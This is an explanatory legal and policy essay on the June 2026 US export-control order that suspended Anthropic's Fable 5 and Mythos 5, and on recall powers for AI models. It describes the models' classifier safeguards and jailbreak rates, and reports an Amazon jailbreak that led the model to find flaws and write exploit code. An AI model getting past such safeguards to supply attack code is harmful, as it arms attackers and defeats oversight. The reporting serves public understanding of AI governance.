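# Government recall powers and export controls on frontier AI models: what they can and cannot reach

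## The June 2026 order and the terms needed to follow it

On 12 June 2026, the United States Department of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic that it would need a government licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched both models three days earlier. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone that evening. The order lasted 18 days. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, described it as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

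An export control requires a government licence before an item or technology goes abroad or reaches a foreign person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company, without public rulemaking, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Anthropic received such a letter. Lawyers immediately disagreed over whether the underlying rules cover a service used over the internet. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. In practice the letter was a recall, meaning a government order that ends or suspends the availability of a model already in use. Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to serve only them.

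### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were frontier models, a term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* defines weights as the numerical parameters that a model learns during training; together with the model's architecture, the plan by which a computer combines those numbers, they are the entire working model. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them like any other file and, with enough computing power, run the model whether or not its developer agrees.

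Anthropic's models are hosted models, which means the weights stay on servers that the company or its cloud partners run. A user sends a request (a prompt) over the internet and gets an answer back, but never sees the weights. The provider therefore keeps a good deal of control after launch. It can search the traffic for signs of misuse, change a filter, close an account or switch the whole model off, which took Anthropic less than five hours on 12 June.

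The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download them. The developer cannot then shut off the downloaded copies, because they run on machines that it does not own and may not know about.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

In April 2026 Anthropic had announced an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected companies could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and fix weaknesses in software that many others depend on. To sell such a capable model to everyone, Anthropic needed safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring intended to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

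The result was Fable 5, which shares one underlying model with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The two have different names because their safeguards differ. The model is trained to decline dangerous requests, and classifiers, which are separate and smaller AI systems, screen requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on the answers of another), Anthropic's next-most-capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no such handover. Anthropic also keeps 30 days of traffic and checks it for patterns of misuse. Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at launch only the Glasswing partners could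 use it.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how Anthropic dealt with this. If requests about computer security are ranked from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, the classifiers are meant to block those past a certain cut-off. Anthropic set Fable 5's cut-off well toward the harmless end, so the classifiers also block a wide band of requests that are probably innocent, which it calls the safety margin. As a result, they flag some of programmers' ordinary debugging. But a request that they wrongly let through will often fall within the margin, where it can do little harm.

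A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user deal with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". The company also calls some jailbreaks minor, meaning that they reach only into the safety margin. Much of the dispute in June was over which of these terms applied.

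No developer knows how to rule out jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put sophisticated attackers' success rate at around 50% when they had ten attempts. Fable 5 did better in tests before its launch. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they find, turned up no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first look, as Anthropic disclosed on the day of launch. So the company expected jailbreaks and had said so publicly. It aimed to make the broad ones slow and difficult enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

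### A model and the capability it gives

Understanding an export control on an AI model requires distinguishing the model from its capabilities. A model is a set of weights, or a service built on them, with an owner and a name. A capability is something a person can do with the model's help, such as finding an unknown flaw in a web browser and writing a program that exploits it. People blur the two in everyday talk, as in "Mythos is dangerous", which is harmless for many purposes.

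Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights but give their users very different capabilities. A Glasswing partner who asks Mythos 5 for help with an attack gets the full skill of the underlying model. A member of the public who sends the same request to Fable 5 gets a reply from Opus 4.8 instead. A successful jailbreak narrows that difference without changing the weights.

Conversely, several models from different companies may be able to do the same job. People who assess misuse therefore ask about "uplift", which Anthropic uses to mean help towards serious harm that the person could not have had from other sources. A model's uplift depends on what else is available at the time, so it can fall to zero without any change to the model if another source catches up.

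### From launch to return

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the date several times beforehand and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved it.

That same week, researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5. They found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon notified Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials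 on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

On Friday 12 June officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, but the models stayed up. Anthropic says the letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. Lutnick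 said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, and he threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries the Reuters report.

The licence requirement also covered "deemed exports". Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's own country. A Canadian engineer working in San Francisco therefore could not be given access without a licence, and neither could Anthropic's own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality at the time of each request, and it did not. By about 10 pm both models were offline everywhere. The company's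 other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, and talks went on for two weeks. The first relief came on 26 June and covered only Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

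The version with fewer safeguards came back before the heavily guarded one, which Anthropic had built for the public. That sequence makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted a filter.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in return for commitments from Anthropic, and reserved the right to reimpose them. Most accounts say the controls lasted 18 days, which counts to the lifting of the order, but Fable 5 did not return to users worldwide until the next day, 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, but the company described no change to the underlying model.

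### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on technology and formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, gave the administration's account on X on 13 June (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way through the guardrails that separate the consumer product from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks rejected the idea that the flaw was minor, arguing that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon is serious. "The Admin did this reluctantly," he wrote (quoted in Reece, 2026).

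Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic said it would comply, but it disagreed that such a finding justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It wrote that no frontier developer could launch anything under that standard.

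Despite their different tones, both accounts accept that someone got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards were meant to prevent, and neither disputes that the model was still running when the letter came. Anthropic has some outside support for its view of how serious the finding was. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had been shown the Amazon report by Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions any defender would ask. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* likewise called it odd that the capabilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. However, Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the finding of vulnerabilities. Its fuller account of 30 June also mentioned the code that demonstrated an exploit, and said that every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration.

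The government's alarm can also be defended regardless of what Amazon's researchers actually extracted. According to CyberScoop, officials took the report as a sign that worse jailbreaks were close, and Anthropic had itself written that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. On that view, even a limited jailbreak found within days of launch is a worrying sign about the model's safeguards. Anthropic's response was about what the jailbreak had extracted, so even if entirely right, it does not settle whether worse ones were close.

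It is harder to establish who warned whom, and when. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and would say only that there was a "national security threat". It is also unclear what "fix" meant. A developer can block one known technique in days or weeks, and Anthropic later did so. But Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer can supply. If Amodei was refusing that demand, "refused to fix" is a harsh description. In late July, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) still listed the technical details of the jailbreak claims, and whether any third party had validated them, as unclear.

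The government and Anthropic had reasons to distrust each other before the order. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic was contesting the label in court. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order, but Rasser thought an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part.

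### What the order named and what officials feared

Motives aside, any government would face a mismatch between the products an order names and the level of skill it is meant to control. The letter applied to two products of one company. These were the controlled artefacts, meaning the particular models, sets of weights or services that an order names. But the worry officials described applied to any model with enough skill, whoever made it. One official told Axios that other models on the market were no threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration.

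Six days after the letter, four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick a dozen questions, including whether the capability of concern was unique to any developer or model, and whether other models still in unrestricted public use, including open-weight ones, had it too. A licence requirement can take a named model away from its users. But if another company offers a model with the same capability, or somebody has already downloaded the weights of one, the requirement may barely affect the people the government worries about. How much of the capability it fears does a government restrict when it restricts a named model?

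## Whether using a hosted model is an export

An export control can only restrict exports, so if nothing counts as an export when somebody types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer, the June order had no legal authority over most of the people who lost access to the model. Whether anything does depends on a few definitions. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that these definitions suit one party passing an identifiable item to another but are awkward to apply to a service anyone can call at any time.

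### How a company comes to need a licence

The United States controls "dual-use" items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent legal authority for these regulations, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains.

A company often needs an export licence because its product is on the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has a classification number, and the exporter checks the entry against the destination. No entry in force covers AI model weights, because the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that created one.

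A product that is not on the list can still need a licence because of who will use it. A seller can ship a laptop freely to a school in Lyon, but needs a licence to ship the same laptop to a customer it knows is the GRU, Russia's military intelligence directorate. The seller's knowledge normally triggers the requirement, but a confidential "is informed" letter from BIS imposes it even without that knowledge and takes effect at once. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein. Nobody doubted that shipping a chip to China was an export.

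BIS can use a letter to require a licence for an export, but not to expand what counts as an export.

### What the June letter cited

Lutnick relied on one regulation and one statute. Under the regulation, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may require a licence for specific exports when there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military-intelligence work in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a further group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea. BIS may also require one for exports that might reach those countries' military intelligence organisations, wherever they are. BIS presumes it will refuse a licence under this section, so the requirement works much like a ban with exceptions.

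The rule applies to a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person. The Harvard Law Review calls the choice of section odd for that reason, and adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Four members of Congress asked for the factual basis in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo's office published.

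Commerce's best reply probably rests on the word "diversion". A customer in Paris can lend an account to someone else, and a user in Moscow can disguise where a request comes from, so an internet service open to any foreigner is to some degree open to the GRU. Commerce seems to have reasoned this way. When Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", Axios reported. But the section covers "specific" exports, and only a loose reading of that word would include every use of a model by every non-American.

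Lutnick cited *§ 4817* of the U.S. Code, which directs the Commerce Secretary to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The statute also allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress foresaw letters of this general kind.

However, the controls apply to technology that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. The several departments involved must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology and how well a control would limit its spread, and they must give the public notice and time to comment. Liccardo and the other members asked whether Commerce had followed this process before it acted against the two models. (They cited the wrong subsection for the notice requirement, but the requirement exists.) Commerce could answer that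 an interim control is useless if it has to wait for public comment. That is a fair point about the purpose of interim controls, but the text still ties them to technology identified through the process. The process would also have required officials to consider whether other countries' models could already do the same things.

### Weights, outputs or any access

Rozenshtein separates three things that an order like this one could control: the model's weights, particular outputs, or any access to the running model.

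The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic copied them to a server in Frankfurt, that would be an export in the traditional sense. A control on the weights would affect Anthropic's own staff, but not ordinary users, who never receive them. An engineer in San Francisco who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident would need a licence to keep working directly with the weights. Rozenshtein thinks this could backfire, because it might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Over time, it would also make it harder for American AI companies to recruit abroad.

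A control on outputs would apply to what the model writes. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for the development or use of other items they cover, including some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A detailed answer about building such software might qualify, but ordinary answers, such as recipes, would not. Foreign users could keep using the model for most purposes if the company could reliably identify the dangerous answers.

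A control on any access to a model affects every foreign user, whatever they ask it, and it also affects other companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that had built the models into their own products. If an American firm's coding tool automatically sends requests to Fable 5, and an engineer from India uses the tool in the firm's Chicago office, the firm may have made a deemed export of its own, even if no one there has used Claude directly.

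The June letter does not make clear which of the three Commerce meant. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the restricted acts as sending the model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Each of these involves moving or disclosing the model. Anthropic could have argued that answering a prompt does neither, and that the letter therefore restricted only what it did with the weights. It had little reason to test that reading while Lutnick was threatening criminal penalties and officials were demanding that the models come down.

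The letter of 26 June leaves much less doubt that Commerce regards use of a hosted model as an export. It exempts approved customers' foreign employees, which Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, takes as a sign that the government had deemed exports in mind. Those employees use the hosted service and don't need the weights, so they would not have needed an exemption unless Commerce regarded that use as an export.

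### The argument that access is an export

Outsiders have had to reconstruct the government's legal case. Its best version has three steps:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are technology that the export regulations cover.
2. When a foreign person uses one of them, the provider releases that technology, or at least risks releasing it through distillation.
3. A release of covered technology to a foreign person is an export.

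The claim that the models are covered technology is the easiest to defend. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both treat the weights as technology. The control list has no entry for weights, but BIS can apply its military-intelligence rule to any item subject to the regulations, listed or not.

Section 734.7 may give Anthropic a defence, because it excludes from the regulations software that has become widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review considers this defence plausible, given that Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale. It looks weak on the facts, since the public received the model's answers while Anthropic kept the weights. But the exception also creates a problem for Commerce. If everyone who used Fable 5 received its technology, then Anthropic had given that technology to a vast public by 12 June, and it starts to look published. If users did not receive the technology,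 then giving them access released nothing. Commerce could reply that opening an account for one customer releases the technology to that customer without publishing it to the world, but it would have to defend that position against both objections.

The claim that access amounts to release is much harder to defend. Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) revised the definitions of "export", "release" and "published". It explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, because the person has to learn something about the technology inside it, according to Harvard Law Review. Potential access is not a release either. The State Department took the same position that year for military technology, where a release happens only when a foreign person "does actually access technical data", according to Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer* (2016).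 Someone who uses Fable 5 does not see its weights, architecture or source code, and learns what the model can do rather than how it works.

BIS has also treated cloud services as outside its controls in several advisory opinions since 2009, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes. A foreign company that rents time on chips in an American data centre therefore receives no export, even if it could not lawfully buy the chips. Using a hosted model is similar, because the provider's software runs on the provider's machines.

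These opinions are weaker protection than a statute would be, and BIS could change its position. Commerce might also point to the real difference that a rented server does what the customer already knows how to program, while a frontier model supplies skill the customer may lack. That is a good reason to want a rule about models, but it does not help much under the existing definition, which depends on whether the foreign person has obtained the technology, not on how useful the service was.

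So the government's case relies heavily on distillation. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that access is equivalent to release because a determined user could distil the model. Anthropic has strengthened this argument by warning that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted capabilities from its models this way. The worry may also have helped prompt the order. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report had a single source, however, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

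The regulations already make a comparable distinction between source code, which programmers write and people can read, and object code, which computers run and people mostly cannot read. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company makes a deemed export if it shares source code or other controlled technology with a foreign person inside the country, but the rule expressly leaves out object code. BIS excluded object code even though a skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make model access one.

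This comparison helps only with users inside the United States. Object code sent abroad is still an export, because the item has left the country. Commerce faces a different obstacle with a user in Berlin. The ordinary definition of export requires a shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States, and here the weights stay in place while only the model's answer is sent abroad.

Distillation is also a poor reason to treat one person's question as a transfer of the whole model, as Commerce needs to do. Distillation takes a massive number of queries, so it could support a limit on bulk use or a ban on suspicious accounts. The distiller also ends up with another model that has its own weights, not a copy of Fable 5.

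Commerce's military-intelligence rule allows it to act on an "unacceptable risk", meaning a risk about what will happen to an item once someone exports it. Commerce might try to rely on that wording, but the rule presupposes an export and does not cover the chance that one may occur later.

A release to a foreign person inside the United States clearly counts as an export. The regulations define such a release as a "deemed export," and according to the Harvard Law Review, Congress has in effect accepted that definition.

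Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, calls the government's case persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly, but it assumes there was a deemed export to stop. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described Commerce as stretching the law to target "mere usage", which seems closer to what happened. Under the rules in force that June, the government had a strong case for controlling the weights but a weak one for restricting ordinary users.

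### A Canadian in Boston

A Canadian programmer who lives in Boston on a work visa might ask a model hosted in Virginia to review the code of a payroll program. She is a foreign person because she is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. (With a green card she would not be, and the export question would not arise.) Her request and the model's answer both stay in the country, so any export must be a deemed one, which the regulations would treat as an export to Canada. This would be true even if she had been born in Iran, because the regulations use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

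If the government controls only the weights, she needs no licence, because they stay in Virginia and she never sees them.

Even if export controls cover a model's outputs, a user needs no licence to receive an explanation of a rounding error in a payroll program, because that information isn't necessary for building anything on a control list. If the model instead finds a flaw in a widely used web server and writes a working attack, the user has certainly received the attack code. Whether that required a licence depends on whether the code counts as controlled technology, or as information necessary to develop a controlled item. The provider may not be able to tell until the model has written it.

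If the government controls access, the provider needs a licence before she can ask the model anything, even about a payroll program, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial. Canada is not one of the countries covered by the military-intelligence rule, so Commerce would have to justify the licence requirement by the risk of diversion.

If a colleague in Boston handed a foreign national a disk with the compiled object code of some controlled software, there would be no deemed export, and she could take the disk home and run it. It would be strange if querying a hosted model, which gives her no copy of the program, counted as a greater disclosure.

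If she asks from Toronto instead, the weights stay where they are, but the answer leaves the United States. That is an actual export if the answer contains controlled technology. The June letter covered foreign destinations as well as foreign persons, so if access counts as an export, an American colleague travelling with her would have needed a licence too.

### Other legal grounds

A control on outputs would avoid the dispute over release, because a user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick did not impose one. As Harvard Law Review points out, the letter named the two models and did not mention individual outputs or the controlled items they might help to build. Answers that nobody has yet asked for are also only potentially accessible, so Commerce would face the same problem it had with the models. Rozenshtein argues that fear of certain outputs could justify a blanket ban only as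 a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those outputs. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards could.

Yet outputs are the closest of the three possible targets to the capability that worried officials. Instructions for attacking a web server are the same information whether they come from Fable 5, a competitor's model or a human consultant. A licence requirement for such information would therefore apply to every provider, whereas the June letter applied to one. It would also be hard to administer, because each company would have to classify answers as its model produced them, using the kind of filters that officials had just decided not to trust.

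The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict many kinds of transactions as well as exports. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But Commerce cannot simply use a power from a different statute to widen the meaning of "release" in its own regulations, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. An existing emergency order on information and communications technology is also a poor fit. It was written for imports, and it requires agencies to decide whether particular countries or persons are foreign adversaries, which is hard to reconcile with a restriction on Canadians and everyone else.

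Sanctions law also exempts "informational materials" under the Berman Amendment, which prevents the president from using emergency powers to block the flow of information. An AI model's answers arguably qualify. Harvard Law Review is right that the export regulations generally lack this limit, but it overlooks a clause in § 4817 of the U.S. Code, the statute Lutnick cited. The clause bars the Secretary from using that section to control technology described in the part of sanctions law that contains the exemption. So if a model or its answers are informational materials, Commerce also loses § 4817 as a legal basis and has to rely on the military-intelligence rule alone.

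### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026. It asked a judge to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claims that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to building and running its platform. Legion also said that each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*.

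Legion's legal claims targeted the weak points in the government's case. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute. It also disputed that access to a model in the cloud is a release, and it invoked the exemption for informational materials.

Legion was an unusual plaintiff because it was an American company, and the order did not forbid it to use Fable 5. Government lawyers might have replied that its dispute was with Anthropic. Legion could have answered that a complete shutdown was the predictable result of an order that took effect immediately and depended on nationality.

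Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls and Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided between these positions. The government is still free to make the same argument in another letter. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

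### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove most of the difficulty by giving BIS direct power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access as it does exports, reexports and transfers, including through licences and penalties.

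The bill's supporters mainly had chips in mind. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes it as closing a loophole that lets foreign adversaries use advanced American chips over the internet even though they may not buy them. IAPS, an AI policy institute, estimates that the computing power China reportedly reaches this way could raise its total by at least 60 per cent in 2026. But IAPS also notes that the bill could affect how BIS treats remote access to AI models.

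The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, proposed the same measure again on 17 June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawler's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, "from a location other than where the item is physically located". The provider is responsible if it knowingly, recklessly or negligently allows this access. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) quotes a condition from the House bill that the Secretary must first determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

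That definition clearly covers the Canadian programmer, because she is a foreign person in Boston using a model whose weights are in Virginia. If the Secretary had made the necessary determination about the model, BIS could require a licence for her use of it without having to show that she had learned anything about how it works. The reference to negligence would probably push providers to check nationality, which Anthropic was unable to do in June.

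Opponents of the June order can cite the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have power over foreign use of American software as a service. Rozenshtein observes that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls have not traditionally covered such use. The bill supports the opponents' argument only weakly, because one chamber's vote in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. IAPS also describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority, so BIS may already have had some of it.

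The Senate moved more slowly than the House. Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons had introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025), on 17 December 2025, and it went to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. According to IAPS, the companion bill includes clarifications meant to keep low-risk software services out of the controls. The House bill was pending in the same committee when Latham & Watkins (2026) reviewed it. On 25 June, the day before Commerce began allowing Mythos 5 to return, FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass the measure.

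## What a power to recall a model covers

Even if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, Commerce would still be taking a product off the market by using a rule about who may receive a technology. The European Union already has a power designed for taking products off the market. Members of Congress and officials in California have proposed several more, but none is law.

### Recall and similar powers

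A recall is a government order to take a model away from people who already use it, and the provider faces a penalty for ignoring it. A company that withdraws a faulty model on its own initiative is making a business decision, even if news reports call it a recall. A recall can also be partial. The order might require the provider to slow the model down, switch off one feature or limit access to a list of customers.

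Under a system of approval before launch, nobody outside the company may use the model until an official agrees, so a slow regulator keeps even a harmless model from the public. With a recall power, the model is already in use, and a dangerous one keeps running until the regulator acts.

An export licence depends on who receives the item and where it is going. If Anthropic had checked passports at sign-up, the June letter would not have become a recall. Every American customer, and any foreign agent who had borrowed an American's account, would have kept using a model that officials considered dangerous.

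A technical shutdown requirement obliges a developer to build and maintain the means of stopping its model, even if no one ever orders it to use them, much as factories fit emergency stop buttons. A provider can stop a chatbot by closing its website. Stopping a model that works as an agent is harder, because it carries out long tasks by running programs and using other computers. A task already under way on someone else's machine may continue after the website closes.

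Officials can also ask a developer to take a model offline, as they asked Anthropic on 12 June before any letter arrived. If Anthropic had agreed, both models would still have gone offline, but customers would have had no order to challenge in court and no official statement of the reasons.

### Recalled cars and recalled models

When a carmaker recalls a car with a faulty airbag, the car stays in its owner's garage. The carmaker writes to the owner, the owner has to book a repair, and some never do. A hosted model leaves no copies with customers, so a recall can be complete within hours, as it was in June. (Open-weight models are harder to recall than cars, because every downloaded copy can produce more copies.)

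A recall stops a model from giving further help, but users keep the answers it has already given. If Fable 5 wrote somebody a working attack program on Thursday, the program still worked on Saturday.

Regulators usually recall a product to get it repaired, which doesn't always require taking it back. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States by sending them new software. Anthropic's new classifier was a repair of this kind. An airbag either meets a published safety standard or fails it, but no such standard existed for a frontier model's resistance to jailbreaks. While the models were offline, Anthropic and the government therefore had to negotiate what would count as a repair. A model may also alarm officials because it works well, in which case there may be no defect to repair.

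### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category that includes today's frontier models. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. This is the only power compared here that is in force and expressly covers recalling a model.

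Elsewhere the Act defines two of those verbs, "recall" and "withdraw", but only for AI systems, meaning finished products built on models. Recalling a system means getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Withdrawing one means stopping a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. For a hosted model the two are nearly the same, because the provider does both by switching off the service.

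Although the article uses the word "request", a provider that fails to comply can face a fine under Article 101 of the Act of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The trigger for a recall is loose. Before the Commission asks for measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, roughly one that could do large-scale harm across the EU. The clause on recall does not repeat this condition and requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act sets a more explicit test for risk-reduction measures than for a recall, which is the more severe step. But EU law also requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, and a court would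 probably want better evidence for a recall than for a new filter.

The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider commits to measures against a systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. Anthropic's June settlement was similar, with commitments in return for access, but the talks began after the models had gone offline.

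The Commission needs to examine a model to judge its risk. Draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

In the United States, the main arrangement for new models is formally voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter. The order asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before launch (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). It explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before launch (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The order therefore creates no recall power, and a company that declines the review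 does not violate it.

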